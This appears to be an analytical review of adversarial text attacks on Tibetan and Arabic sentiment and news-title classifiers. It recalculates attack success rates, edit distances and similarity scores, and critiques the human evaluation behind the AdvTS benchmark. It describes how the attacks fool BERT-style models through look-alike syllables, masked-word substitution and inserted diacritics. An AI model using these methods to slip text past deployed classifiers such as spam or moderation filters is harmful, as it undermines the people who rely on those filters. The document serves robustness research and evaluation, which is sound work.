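The accuracy drops and the published success rates (76.05%) both match to two decimal places, so the two columns almost certainly describe the same adversarial texts, measured in different units. Dividing 5.06 letter edits by 1.64 syllable edits gives about 3.1 letter edits per replaced syllable, which is plausible because the titles average about four letters per syllable (63.6 letters and 15.5 syllables).

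Dividing the two distances by the length of the text removes most of the gap between them. The attack changed about 10.6% of the syllables and 8.0% of the letters. A reader who overlooks the unit can still rank two attacks in the wrong order. On this classifier, the syllable-level version of TSCheater has an average edit distance of 2.57 letters. It seems to change more than TSAttacker if 2.57 is compared with TSAttacker's distance of 1.64 syllables, but TSAttacker's distance in letters is 5.06.

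Edit distance also gives little information about which syllables an attack puts in. Cao and colleagues varied TSAttacker's limit on the angle between the old and new syllables from 30 to 45 to 60 degrees (minimum cosines of 0.87, 0.71 and 0.50). As the limit loosened, the accuracy drop and success rate rose across their six victim models, but edit distance showed no clear relationship to the limit. The researchers concede that at wide angles the new syllable may not be very similar to the old one.

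The average edit distance changes little because a looser limit has two opposing effects. It gives the attack more candidates for each position, some of which reduce the probability of the true label faster, so the attack may need fewer replacements. It also lets the attack succeed on harder texts, which take more replacements. Edit distance also counts one syllable edit whether the replacement is a near-synonym or an unrelated syllable. An evaluator who reported only success rate and edit distance would have concluded that 60 degrees was the best setting, because it fools the model more often with about the same amount of change.

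### Attacks on titles the model already got wrong

The success rates for TSAttacker and TSTricker do not follow the usual definition of ASR. Cao and colleagues' TSTricker paper divides the number of texts whose predicted label changed by all texts in the test set, including those the model had misclassified before the attack. TSAttacker's figures fit the same definition, since 76.05% of 927 titles is almost exactly 705, whereas 76.05% of the 624 titles that CINO-base had labelled correctly is not close to a whole number.

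Changing a wrong label can make it right. In the sentiment data, which have only two labels, it always does, and this makes it possible to work out the usual ASR. CINO-base labelled 743 of the 1,000 test sentences correctly before TSAttacker and 519 afterwards, and the attack changed 638 labels. If $F$ is the number of correct labels that became wrong and $R$ is the number of wrong labels that became right, then

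$$F+R=638,\qquad F-R=743-519=224$$

so $F=431$ and $R=207$. The attack corrected 207 of the model's 257 original mistakes. The usual ASR is 431/743, or 58%, a little below the published 63.8%. Dividing the accuracy drop by the starting accuracy, which gives the ASR when an attacker leaves the model's errors alone, yields only 30% here. The accuracy drop is a net figure in these studies, and it can hide a large part of what the attack did.

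With twelve classes, the published figures don't determine a single value for the usual ASR, because a wrong label can also change into another wrong one. For TSAttacker against CINO-base on titles, the figures are compatible with any value from 64% to 84%.

The effect is clearest for the syllable-level version of TSTricker, which changed the label of 926 of the 927 titles on the same classifier. It must therefore have flipped at least 623 of the 624 titles that CINO-base had classified correctly. Accuracy still fell by only 54 points from 67%, because about 120 titles that CINO-base had misclassified received the right label after the attack.

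### Three attacks on eight classifiers

The three attacks choose replacements differently. TSAttacker looks for syllables with similar vectors. TSTricker hides a syllable or word, asks a language model to fill the gap and tries the 50 most likely answers. These fit the context but may not mean the same as the original. For example, in "the hotel was ___", a language model will predict "dirty" as readily as "clean". TSCheater uses a database of syllables that look alike. TSTricker and TSCheater each have a syllable-level and a word-level version.

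Cao and colleagues report the accuracy drop, edit distance in letters and cosine similarity for all five versions on the eight victim models. The averages over the four classifiers for each collection are as follows.

| Attack | Titles: accuracy drop (points) | Titles: letters changed | Titles: cosine | Sentiment: accuracy drop (points) | Sentiment: letters changed | Sentiment: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
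| TSAttacker | 35 | 5.3 | 0.97 | 22 | 7.6 | 0.98 |
| TSTricker, syllable | 54 | 5.2 | 0.96 | 43 | 7.0 | 0.98 |
| TSTricker, word | 54 | 12.1 | 0.89 | 41 | 16.1 | 0.93 |
| TSCheater, syllable | 53 | 2.4 | 0.97 | 38 | 3.5 | 0.99 |
| TSCheater, word | 55 | 3.8 | 0.95 | 38 | 8.8 | 0.95 |

TSAttacker lowered accuracy the least on all eight classifiers. At the syllable level, TSTricker lowered accuracy more than TSCheater on all four sentiment classifiers and two of the four title classifiers, while TSCheater lowered it more on the other two. Measured by edit distance, the syllable-level TSCheater changed the fewest letters on all eight.

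Moving from syllables to whole words more than doubled the number of letters that TSTricker changed, but on average it did not lower accuracy any further. It probably also changed the meaning more. Cao and colleagues report that native speakers thought the syllable-level TSTricker preserved the meaning of texts while the word-level version changed it. They don't say how many speakers or texts were involved, so this is informal evidence. One of their examples is a title about Chinese people in Australia describing their feelings when travelling in Xizang. TSTricker replaced part or all of the word for "travelling", and the classifier changed the title's label from tourism to politics. If the altered title no longer mentions travel, "tourism" may no longer be the right label.

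Visual similarity comes from the experiments that introduced TSCheater. On Tibetan-BERT with news titles, the syllable-level attacks scored:

| Attack | Accuracy drop (points) | Edit distance (letters) | Cosine similarity | Visual similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAttacker | 34.2 | 5.20 | 0.965 | 0.547 |
| TSTricker | 51.2 | 4.07 | 0.960 | 0.567 |
| TSCheater | 47.1 | 1.69 | 0.955 | 0.715 |

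TSTricker lowers accuracy the most, TSCheater does best on edit distance and visual similarity, and TSAttacker does best on cosine similarity, though only by 0.01.

### Why cosine similarity hardly separates the attacks

The three cosines in the last table correspond to angles of about 15, 16 and 17 degrees. Cao and colleagues computed the cosines from the vectors that Tibetan-BERT assigns to pieces of text and decided the differences were too small to use for filtering.

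A simple model shows why they are so small. Suppose that the vector of a title is the average of its $n$ syllable vectors, that these all have length 1 and that different syllables are at right angles to each other. An attacker replaces $k$ syllables, and each new syllable has cosine $c$ with the one it replaces. The cosine between the two titles is then

$$\cos(\theta)=\frac{(n-k)+kc}{n}=1-\frac{k}{n}(1-c)$$

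For an average title of 15.5 syllables with 1.64 replaced, the result is 0.97 if the new syllables are fairly close to the old ones ($c=0.7$) and 0.89 if they are unrelated ($c=0$). In this model, reasonable and random substitutes therefore differ by less than a tenth of the scale. Real syllable vectors usually share some common direction, which would narrow the difference further.

The model also explains why only the word-level TSTricker has a clearly lower cosine on titles. TSTricker changes about twelve letters per title, so $k/n$ is larger. As with TextFooler in English, the score mostly reflects the amount of change.

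Cosine similarity has another weakness when an attack relies on misspellings. A model that splits text into syllables looks up a vector for each one, and these vectors come from the contexts in which the syllables occur. Two syllables that differ by one small stroke can therefore have quite unrelated vectors, so cosine similarity doesn't measure how closely TSCheater's substitutes resemble the original syllables. On titles classified by Tibetan-BERT, TSCheater changed a third as many letters as TSAttacker but had a slightly lower cosine similarity.

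### Comparing images of the text

To compute visual similarity, a program draws the original text and the adversarial text as images and compares their pixels. Cao and colleagues name the normalised cross-correlation coefficient as a suitable measure. In its usual form, for pixel values $a_p$ and $b_p$ with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, it is

$$r=\frac{\sum_p (a_p-\bar a)(b_p-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_p (a_p-\bar a)^2\ \sum_p (b_p-\bar b)^2}}$$

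Identical images score 1, images with no linear relationship score 0, and an image scores −1 against its own negative. Subtracting the averages stops two images from getting a high score just because both are mostly white.

The coefficient is very sensitive to position. In a strip of eight pixels with ink in the first, fourth and sixth, removing the ink from the sixth lowers the score to 0.75, while moving the whole pattern one pixel to the right lowers it to −0.6. In a line of text, a replacement that is slightly wider than the original pushes everything after it to the right, so the coefficient compares those letters with the wrong part of the other image.

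This affects how to read scores like 0.547. TSAttacker replaces between one and two syllables of a title. If the score were an average over all the syllables, with 1 for each unchanged syllable, it would be about 0.89 even if the new syllables looked nothing like the old ones. A score of 0.547 must come from some other calculation, for example from comparing images of whole titles, where later letters shift, or from scoring only the replaced syllables. In either case, it doesn't mean that a reader would see only half of the title unchanged.

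Visual similarity separates the attacks better than cosine similarity does, with a spread of 0.17 against 0.01. It also requires only a font, so it is useful for languages without a sentence encoder. Hindi and Bengali are good candidates because their scripts also contain many pairs of letters that readers confuse.

But TSCheater picks replacements that look similar to the original, so a measure of visual similarity is bound to favour it, much as the grammar checker LanguageTool favoured the strict version of TextFooler. A high visual score also isn't evidence that the original label still applies. *Yig* and *yid* look alike but mean different things, and a reader who notices the difference may assume the new word was intended. Testing whether people accept such texts requires human judges.

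### From adversarial texts to the AdvTS benchmark

Cao and colleagues asked annotators about this while building AdvTS, the first benchmark for the robustness of Tibetan classifiers. They used their own system, HITL-GAT (human-in-the-loop generation of adversarial texts). It fine-tunes the victim models, runs the attacks, helps people select the good results and tests other models on the selection. When a new model or attack appears, researchers can repeat the steps so that the benchmark doesn't consist only of texts that fooled an outdated model.

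For AdvTS they ran all three attacks on the two Tibetan-BERT classifiers and selected texts in two steps. First, a program discarded every adversarial text whose edit distance, in letters, exceeded 10% of the length of the text. Three annotators then compared each remaining text with its original and rated it from 1 to 5:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1, definite reject | The changes significantly alter the appearance or the meaning |
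| 2, reject | The changes do alter the appearance or the meaning |
| 3, marginal | The changes alter the appearance or the meaning, but not too much |
| 4, accept | After five seconds of careful looking or thinking, the annotator finds only slight alterations |
| 5, definite accept | After five seconds, the annotator finds no alteration in appearance, or none in meaning |

A text entered the benchmark only if all three annotators gave it a 4 or a 5. This rule is strict, because if each annotator independently accepted 80% of the texts, only 51% would pass.

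The scale itself is more lenient because the "or" in its top score lets a text earn a 5 by looking the same even if its meaning has changed, or by meaning the same even if it looks different. TSCheater can earn a 5 for appearance and TSAttacker for meaning, and the score does not record which criterion was met. Unlike TextFooler's judges, the annotators also did not label the adversarial texts from scratch. A rating of 4 or 5 is therefore only indirect evidence that the original label still applies, and this evidence is weakest for look-alikes that are real words.

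The first filter affects the attacks unequally. A title of average length (63.6 letters) may have up to six changed letters, enough for TSAttacker to replace about two syllables. In a 25-letter title the limit is two, so most whole-syllable replacements fail. The syllable-level TSCheater changes fewer than two letters on average and can pass even in short titles. The word-level TSTricker changes about ten, or 16% of an average title, so a typical TSTricker text never reached an annotator.

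### Counts and shares

The annotators accepted 89 titles from TSAttacker, 30 from TSTricker and 226 from TSCheater. By count, TSCheater is far ahead. But these counts also depend on how often each attack ran and how often it fooled the classifier:

$$\text{accepted texts}=\text{runs}\times\text{flips per run}\times\text{share accepted}$$

TSTricker and TSCheater each had a syllable-level and a word-level run, and the benchmark includes texts from both. TSAttacker had one run. Cao and colleagues do not publish the share of each attack's flips that passed, but we can roughly estimate it by treating the accuracy drop as the share of titles flipped. All rows after the first three in this table are calculated from the published figures.

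| Titles, Tibetan-BERT | TSAttacker | TSTricker | TSCheater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on the 927 test titles | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy drop, summed over runs (points) | 34.2 | 102.5 | 97.4 |
| Accepted titles | 89 | 30 | 226 |
| Drop converted into titles | 317 | 950 | 903 |
| Accepted titles as a share of that number | 28% | 3% | 25% |
| Accepted titles as a share of all attempts | 9.6% | 1.6% | 12.2% |

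As a share of flips, TSAttacker and TSCheater are about equal, and the difference between 28% and 25% could be due to chance. TSCheater has a higher count because it was run twice and flipped more titles in each run. TSTricker is last by every calculation, even though it lowered Tibetan-BERT's accuracy the most.

Annotators saw only the texts that had passed the edit-distance filter, and Cao and colleagues do not report how many passed for each attack. These shares are therefore not rates of human approval. TSTricker's 3% may be low because people disliked its texts, because the filter removed most of them or, more likely, for both reasons.

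The 28% is also an upper estimate, because each wrong label that the attack corrects cancels out a flip in the accuracy drop. Cao and colleagues report that TSAttacker changed 80.9% of Tibetan-BERT's labels on titles, which is 750 titles instead of 317. Dividing by 750 lowers its share to 12%. TSCheater's share would be at least 12% on the same basis, since it cannot have changed more than 1,854 labels in two runs of 927. Which attack has the larger share therefore depends on whether changes to labels that were already wrong count.

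On the sentiment data, the accepted texts number 78, 19 and 151. TSAttacker changed 681 labels and lowered accuracy by 157 sentences. Because there are only two labels, this means it flipped 419 correct labels, and its 78 accepted texts are 19% of those. Dividing by the accuracy drop instead gives a misleading 50%.

The last row of the table avoids the difficulty because it uses only the number of accepted texts and the number of attempts. These figures are the closest in the table to a valid success rate, though the attempts include titles that the classifier had already misclassified. On sentiment, the same calculation gives 7.8% for TSAttacker, 1.0% for TSTricker and 7.6% for TSCheater, so TSCheater does not have the advantage it has on titles.

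Cao and colleagues summarise their results differently. They divide the 345 accepted titles by three attacks to get 115, which they report as 12.4% of the test set. They compare this with AdvGLUE, an English benchmark whose builders found that around 90% of adversarial texts either changed the meaning or divided annotators. The Tibetan figure is close to the roughly 10% that remained in AdvGLUE, but the two have different bases. The Tibetan percentage is based on all test titles, including those that an attack failed to flip, and it treats two runs of an attack as one.

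The counts matter for anyone who uses AdvTS because about two thirds of its titles come from TSCheater, so a model's score depends mainly on how it handles look-alike syllables. The three sizes of CINO classified 49%, 48% and 54% of the adversarial titles correctly. With 345 titles, each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the largest model's lead could be chance. CINO's usual accuracy on titles is around 70%, but the proper comparison would be its accuracy on the unaltered versions of these 345, which the results do not include.

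### DAAttacker and its claim of fluency

李, 曹 and colleagues (2025) present a more recent Tibetan attack, DAAttacker, in *面向分类任务的藏文对抗样本生成* ("Tibetan Adversarial Sample Generation for Classification Tasks"). They report success rates above 90% on several classifiers and describe the adversarial texts as notably fluent and hard to notice.

DAAttacker is a white-box attack that uses the model's gradients to choose the four most important syllables. It can alter each one in six ways, including substituting a similar syllable, swapping two syllables, and inserting or deleting a letter. For each syllable, it picks the alteration that best combines overlap with the original text and effect on the model's prediction.

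The success rate is less remarkable than it sounds. 李 and colleagues count label changes over all texts, as the earlier Tibetan studies do. By this measure, TSTricker had already reached 98% to 99.9% on titles and 91% to 99% on sentiment, with access only to the model's probabilities. The new study mainly compares its attack with TSAttacker and DeepWordBug, an older English attack, and has no results for TSTricker or TSCheater.

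The study measures the quality of the texts by edit distance in letters and a similarity score. It does not report perplexity, grammatical error counts or human ratings, so none of its measures tests fluency directly. A title can have a short edit distance and still be one that no Tibetan speaker would write, since a single inserted letter can turn a syllable into a non-word.

The similarity score is the average syllable vector of each text, compared by angle:

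$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\arccos(\cos\theta)}{\pi}$$

This formula includes the division by π that TextFooler's released code mistakenly left out. 李 and colleagues found that requiring a similarity of at least 0.85 hardly lowered the success rate on titles, and concluded that most of the adversarial texts keep the core meaning. They consider texts that score above 0.9 almost indistinguishable from the originals to a human reader.

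A similarity threshold of 0.85 allows an angle of up to 27 degrees, or a cosine of at least 0.89. In the simple model used above for cosine similarity, replacing one syllable of an average title with an unrelated one gives a cosine of 0.94 and a similarity of 0.885, so the altered title passes. Replacing two gives a similarity of 0.84, which fails. The threshold thus limits how many syllables an attack can replace with unrelated ones, but it still allows one such replacement, which can be enough to reverse a sentiment.

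Averaging also discards the order of the syllables. If DAAttacker swaps two of them, the average vector doesn't change, so the similarity is 1 whether the resulting sentence is fluent or scrambled. The overlap score that the attack uses to choose among alterations also ignores order, because it compares sets of syllables. Swapping syllables was one of the more successful of the six alterations when the researchers tried each on its own.

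The main results also come from runs without any similarity threshold. Measurements therefore support the claimed 90% success rate, but the evidence for fluency is limited to a few printed examples and measures of other properties. Having three annotators rate a random sample of DAAttacker's texts on the AdvTS scale would give better evidence, particularly if they also recorded the label they would assign to each text.

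## Arabic: when two similarity scores disagree

The DAAttacker paper measures similarity by the angle between two text vectors. Alajmi and colleagues report the same angular score for Arabic, along with plain cosine similarity. For one of their attacks, the cosine similarity is above 90% and the angular score is about 50%. They treat both scores as measures of meaning, so at least one is misleading.

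### Five classifiers and six attacks

The researchers fine-tuned five pretrained models to label tweets as positive or negative. AraBERT was pretrained mainly on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. MARBERT was also pretrained on dialect, and CaMeLBERT on standard, dialectal and classical Arabic. mBERT covers 104 languages, and XLM-T is a multilingual model trained on Twitter data. The tweets mix standard Arabic with dialect, and the test set contains about 1,080 tweets.

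The six attacks come from earlier work on spam filters. In a summary of that work, Al-Ajmi, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Arabic Spam Classifiers*, reports that vowel marks alone cut the accuracy of a 99.4% accurate classifier by up to 95%. The attacks on the tweets are:

- Diacritics: insert vowel marks.
- Look-alike letters: replace a letter with one that may differ only by a dot.
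- Dialect spelling: replace letters so that a word looks as if it came from another dialect.
- Masked-word replacement: hide a word and let AraBERT's language model fill the gap. In the sample sentence, "A friend is the one who comforts you in hard times", "friend" becomes "companion".
- Conjunctions: replace a linking word with one of similar meaning. In the sample sentence, one Arabic word for "who" replaces another.
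- Paraphrase: rewrite the whole text with a summarisation model.

The masked-word and conjunction attacks start with the words with the highest SHAP scores, which estimate how much each word contributed to the model's answer. For every attack except the paraphrase, the researchers generated separate texts for each classifier.

### From accuracy drops to success rates

The tables in the study give accuracy before and after each attack. Dividing the drop by the starting accuracy gives the ASR, shown here with the accuracy after the attack in brackets:

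| Attack | AraBERT | MARBERT | CaMeLBERT | mBERT | XLM-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 94% | 99% | 95% | 87% | 94% |
| Diacritics | 98% (2%) | 5% (94%) | 84% (15%) | 48% (45%) | 31% (65%) |
| Look-alike letters | 100% (0%) | 13% (86%) | 82% (17%) | 45% (48%) | 22% (73%) |
| Dialect spelling | 3% (91%) | 2% (97%) | 33% (64%) | 25% (65%) | 15% (80%) |
| Masked-word replacement | 14% (81%) | 39% (60%) | 26% (70.7%) | 45% (47.8%) | 47% (50%) |
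| Conjunctions | 62% (36%) | 2% (97.5%) | 23% (73.5%) | 5% (83%) | 41% (55%) |
| Paraphrase | 85% (14%) | 86% (14%) | 77% (22%) | 68% (28%) | 88% (11%) |

For example, mBERT loses 42 of its 87 points under the diacritics attack, an ASR of 48%.

As with the Tibetan figures, this calculation is exact only if the attack corrected none of the model's existing errors. Alajmi and colleagues do not say whether the accuracy after the attack includes texts that the attack corrected by accident. This could change the result only slightly for MARBERT, which started with 1% errors, but more for mBERT, which started with 13%. If the diacritics had corrected all of mBERT's errors, the attack would have made the model misclassify 55% of the texts to produce a net drop of 42 points, and the ASR would be 63%.

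With about 940 correctly labelled tweets, mBERT's ASR of 48% has a sampling margin of roughly three points either way. Chance could therefore explain the difference between diacritics and look-alike letters on mBERT, but not the difference between AraBERT and MARBERT under the same two attacks.

AraBERT resists masked-word replacement better than any other model, but this may be weak evidence of general robustness because the replacements come from AraBERT's own language model. That model proposes words that it scores as likely in context, and a classifier built on a close relative should handle them well. A fairer comparison would take the replacement words from a model unrelated to any of the five victim models.

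### What a diacritic changes

Arabic letters stand for consonants and long vowels. Small marks above or below the letters, called diacritics, show the short vowels. Writers usually omit these marks because readers can infer the vowels from context. The tweets contained none before the attack.

The letters *k-t-b* can therefore stand for *kataba* ("he wrote"), *kutiba* ("it was written") or *kutub* ("books"). Each mark is a separate character in Unicode, so adding one raises the edit distance by 1. Suppose a tweet of 60 letters contains *k-t-b* meaning "he wrote". An attacker who adds the three marks of *kataba* changes 5% of the text and keeps the meaning. Adding the two marks of *kutub* instead turns the verb into "books", but the edit distance is smaller, at 3.3% of the text.

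An attacker can also add marks that fit no Arabic word, and a reader may ignore them. Edit distance doesn't distinguish between these cases. Comparing images of the text, as the Tibetan researchers did, would hardly help either, because all the marks are tiny. Alajmi and colleagues explain that different diacritics can give the same letters entirely different meanings, yet they also describe the attack as preserving meaning. They don't report how many of the inserted marks produced the original word, another word or a non-word.

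The researchers add that grammar checkers have trouble detecting the attack. A simpler defence is to delete all the diacritics, which a program can do because each mark has its own code. This recovers the original letters exactly, so AraBERT would give the same answer before and after the attack, and its ASR would fall from 98% to 0%. The researchers' own cleaning removed numbers, punctuation and emojis, but not diacritics. The 98% reflects a real weakness if a deployed system lacks this step, which would be trivial to add, but it is weak evidence that AraBERT misunderstands Arabic.

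For mBERT, the diacritics attack changed 10% of the text on average and the look-alike attack changed 18%. Alajmi and colleagues attribute the look-alike attack's higher rates to counting each swapped letter as two edits, a deletion and an insertion. But the edit distance they define counts a substitution as one edit, the same as an insertion, so the higher rate must mean that the attack changed more letters.

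### The angular score and its floor

The angular score comes from Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Sentence Encoder*, who found that it worked better on average than the raw cosine for comparing English sentences. As in DAAttacker, a program finds the angle between the two vectors from their cosine, divides it by $\pi$ and subtracts the result from 1. The angle runs from 0 for the same direction to $\pi$ (180 degrees) for opposite directions, so the score runs from 1 down to 0:

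| Angle | Cosine | Angular score |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 16° | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 37° | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 |

The conversion helps near the top of the scale, where the cosine barely changes with the angle. As the angle grows from 0 to 16 degrees, the cosine falls by only 0.04 while the angular score falls by 0.09, so the angular score separates close pairs better.

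The drawback of the angular score is that its low values are misleading. Two vectors at a right angle have a cosine similarity of 0, which is usually read as having nothing in common, but their angular score is 0.5. Lower scores require vectors that point in partly opposite directions, which sentence encoders rarely produce even for unrelated sentences, so 0.5 is close to the minimum in practice. A reader who sees "51%" in a table may think that half of the meaning survived, but that score corresponds to an angle of 88 degrees and a cosine of 0.03.

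Doubling the score and subtracting 1 corrects for this, so that a right angle counts as 0. A score of 0.51 then becomes 0.02, and 0.61 becomes 0.22.

The angular score always rises when the cosine rises, so if both are computed from the same vectors, they must agree on which of two pairs of texts is closer. Reporting both adds no information about meaning, but it lets readers check the calculations.

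### Checking one score against the other

Three results from Alajmi and colleagues allow this check. The last two columns convert each reported score into the other:

| Attack | Reported cosine | Reported angular score | Angular score expected from the cosine | Cosine implied by the angular score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Diacritics, mBERT | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
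| Conjunctions, AraBERT | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.03 |

For the paraphrases, the two scores agree. They look far apart as percentages, but they correspond to angles of 67 and 69 degrees. For the conjunctions, the cosine indicates nearly identical texts, while the angular score indicates unrelated ones.

Averaging over many tweets doesn't explain the gap. The angular score rises more steeply as the cosine approaches 1, so variation between tweets can only raise its average in this range. If the average cosine is 0.96, the average angular score must be at least 0.91.

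The study's abstract says the conjunction attack keeps semantic similarity high, which is true of the cosine score, but its closing section says conjunctions cause the largest drop in similarity, which is true of the angular score.

The two columns most likely disagree because they were computed from different vectors. Alajmi and colleagues call the angular score "Universal Sentence Encoder", after the model, but don't say what vectors they used for the plain cosine. They may have used word counts, where each different word has its own entry in the vector. With word counts, replacing one conjunction in a tweet of twelve different words gives a cosine of 0.92. A cosine above 90% would then show only that most of the words are the same, which is predictable from the design of the attack.

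A programming error is another possibility. Some software returns the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. If a program put the distance into the angular formula by mistake, a cosine of 0.96 would enter as 0.04 and the result would be 0.51, the same as AraBERT's score. But the same error would give mBERT's diacritics a score of 0.53, not the reported 0.68. No single mistake seems to account for all three rows.

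The angular score implausibly rates a tweet with a replaced conjunction as less similar to the original than a paraphrase that changed 83% of the text. A working encoder should give a score close to 100% when one word for "who" replaces another, as in the sample sentence. The conjunction scores near 50% are therefore no evidence that the attack destroyed the meaning. The cosines above 90% may reflect shared words alone, so they are weak evidence that the meaning survived.

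### Does the encoder know Arabic?

Alajmi and colleagues cite the 2018 version of the Universal Sentence Encoder. Cer and colleagues, who developed that version, state that its models take English strings as input, and they trained it on web text and a collection of English sentence pairs. A later version, presented in *Multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder for Semantic Retrieval* (2019), covers 16 languages, including Arabic. Alajmi and colleagues don't mention this later version, so it is unclear which one they ran.

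The difference matters because an encoder returns a vector for any input, including text in a language it has never seen. It gives no error message, and the resulting similarity looks like any other number between 0 and 1. What the number means depends on how the encoder handles unknown words:

- If all unknown words share one vector, replacing one with another changes nothing. "The hotel was clean" and "the hotel was dirty" would score 1 in an unsupported language, and so would any two sentences with the same number of words.
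- If each unknown word has an arbitrary vector of its own, the score depends on how many words the two texts share. Replacing "clean" with "spotless" costs as much as replacing it with "dirty".
- If the encoder breaks unknown words into letters or fragments, the score mostly reflects spelling. A misspelling with the same meaning may cost more than a short word that reverses the sentence.

An encoder of the first kind makes every word-for-word attack look perfect, which is the most dangerous error for an evaluator. None of the three kinds would normally produce a score near 0.5 when an attack replaces a single conjunction, so poor coverage alone doesn't explain the odd column in the Arabic results, though it would still make the other angular scores uninterpretable.

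Diacritics can cause the same problem in an encoder that does support Arabic. The multilingual version maps characters outside its vocabulary to a single unknown token. Its developers report that the vocabulary covers more than 99% of characters in every language, but they measured this on ordinary text, which in Arabic has few vowel marks. If some marks are missing from the vocabulary, the encoder can't use them to distinguish *kataba* from *kutub*. If they are in the vocabulary but rare in the training text, it may have learned little about them.

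Anyone who reads the language, even without training in linguistics, can check the encoder's coverage of it in an afternoon with a few dozen sentence pairs. Identical sentences must score 1. Random pairs of tweets give the baseline score for that encoder and language. Pairs that differ only in a synonym should score higher than pairs that differ only in a negation or an antonym. If they don't, the score can't show whether an attack kept the meaning.

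Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2024), in *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, avoided the problem of coverage by using an encoder trained on translated sentence pairs in more than 50 languages, including Arabic. They discarded adversarial texts whose cosine similarity to the original was below 0.80. They took this threshold from TextFooler, which uses a different encoder and in effect requires 0.878. The question of where to set the threshold also arises in the Bangla study that uses LaBSE, another multilingual encoder.

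### Do the paraphrases keep the meaning?

Alajmi and colleagues report that the paraphrases changed 83% of the text on average, with a cosine of 39.43% and an angular score of 61.48%, and conclude that they preserve the meaning. The two scores don't support this. Both correspond to roughly the same angle, so the higher angular score isn't additional evidence that the meaning was preserved. A cosine of 0.39 would also fall far short of the 0.80 that Alshahrani and colleagues require, although they used a different encoder.

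A low score doesn't prove that the meaning changed, either. A good paraphrase can use entirely different words, and an encoder that doesn't cover Arabic may give it a low score. Judging whether the meaning changed therefore requires reading the texts.

Alajmi and colleagues print one paraphrase, which shortens "A friend is the one who comforts you in hard times" to "A friend in hard times". It leaves out what the friend does. Many readers will still see the point, much as English speakers understand "a friend in need". But if a paraphrase drops the praise or complaint from a tweet, the sentiment changes. The omission isn't surprising, since the researchers used a model trained to write summaries.

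The printed example also changes less text than average. Deleting the clause removes 13 of the sentence's 29 characters, counting spaces, which is a change of 45%, compared with an average of 83%. Even two unrelated sentences seldom differ by 100%, because some letters match by chance, so 83% may be close to the difference between two random tweets.

The accuracies are a further reason for doubt. All five classifiers were tested on the same paraphrases, which were not tailored to any of them, and their accuracy fell to between 11% and 28%. The task has only two labels, so if the paraphrases had merely removed all trace of sentiment, accuracy on balanced data would have been about 50%. MARBERT and XLM-T, which had started at 99% and 94%, must both have given the "wrong" label to at least 75% of the paraphrases.

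Accurate classifiers may agree so often on the opposite label because the label really has changed and they are right. Alternatively, the researchers may have kept only paraphrases that had already fooled some classifier, or one label may have been much more common in the attacked texts. Asking a few native speakers to label 100 paraphrases, without showing them the originals, would be enough to find out.

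Alajmi and colleagues used no human raters to evaluate any of the six attacks. They state that their adversarial texts are grammatically correct, but report no measure of grammar.

This uncertainty also affects their defence. MARBERT's accuracy on paraphrases rose from 14% to 62.4% after they trained the classifiers on adversarial texts. If they kept the original labels, as is usual in adversarial training, and many paraphrases had changed sentiment, then part of this gain comes from learning to assign labels that no longer fit the text.

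### Arabic studies that asked readers

Two other Arabic studies did use human judges. *Adversarial examples in Arabic language* (Laatyaoui and Saber, 2026) describes an attack that imitates common spelling mistakes. It replaces a letter with one that sounds similar, such as a plain *s* with an emphatic *s*, or adds a silent letter at the end of a word. Making one such change in each of the one, two or five most important words of a book review lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 74.08% to 71.84%, 70.86% and 69.23% respectively.

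The average loss of 3.44% in the abstract is the mean of the three drops in percentage points. Dividing each drop by the starting accuracy gives an ASR of 3.0%, 4.3% and 6.5%. These rates are much lower than the 98% for diacritics on AraBERT, but the two attacks had very different limits. Laatyaoui and Saber changed at most five letters in reviews of about 33 words. They also tried an earlier attack that used look-alike letters and made only one edit per review, which lowered accuracy by 4.28 points, an ASR of 6%. The look-alike attack on the tweets reached 45% against mBERT by changing 18% of the text.

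Laatyaoui and Saber also used a different classifier, bert-base-uncased, an English BERT model that they fine-tuned on Arabic reviews. This probably explains the modest starting accuracy, and it makes the result a poor guide to how models pretrained on Arabic would respond.

Twenty native speakers had 15 seconds per review to spot a change. They noticed 44% of the sound-based edits and 52% of the look-alike ones. With 50 reviews of each kind and one judgement per review, that would be 22 and 26 edits noticed, a difference well within chance. There was a clearer difference between added letters, of which 69% went unnoticed, and replaced letters, of which 33% did. The test measures only whether people see an edit. Unnoticed edits presumably didn't change how readers understood the reviews, but the judges weren't asked what label a review deserved when they did notice an edit.

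The attack by Alshahrani and colleagues ranks words as TextFooler does, takes replacements from AraBERT, and filters them with an Arabic part-of-speech tagger and the multilingual encoder. Four native speakers, two with degrees in Arabic, rated the grammar and meaning of 150 adversarial hotel reviews. For grammar, they rated original and adversarial texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which were which, and the adversarial average was 94.5% to 98% of the original average. For meaning, they saw both versions together, and the results were 86.5% to 88.5%.

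The percentages for meaning are average ratings divided by 5, not shares of texts that passed, so a rater who found every pair "strongly dissimilar" would still produce 20%. The average ratings were 4.3 to 4.4, which is good and higher than Morris and colleagues obtained for TextFooler in English. But raters rated pairs on a scale from "strongly dissimilar" to "strongly similar", and Morris and colleagues had warned that people call two texts similar when most of the words match.

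Alshahrani and colleagues report attack success rates against AraBERT of 51% on hotel reviews and 26% on dialect tweets. They calculate these rates over all 1,000 sampled texts, including those the model had already misclassified. They argue that removing such texts would give a black-box attacker information it shouldn't have. This confuses the attacker with the evaluator, who already has the correct labels and can exclude those texts after the attack.

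They use "accuracy" to mean the average prediction score, which measures the model's confidence. On hotel reviews, this "accuracy" fell only from 32.09% to 32.05% for WordCNN, an older type of neural network, even though the attack succeeded on 50% of texts. On the dialect tweets, AraBERT's average score fell by 26.93 points, which Alajmi and colleagues later cite as a fall in accuracy.

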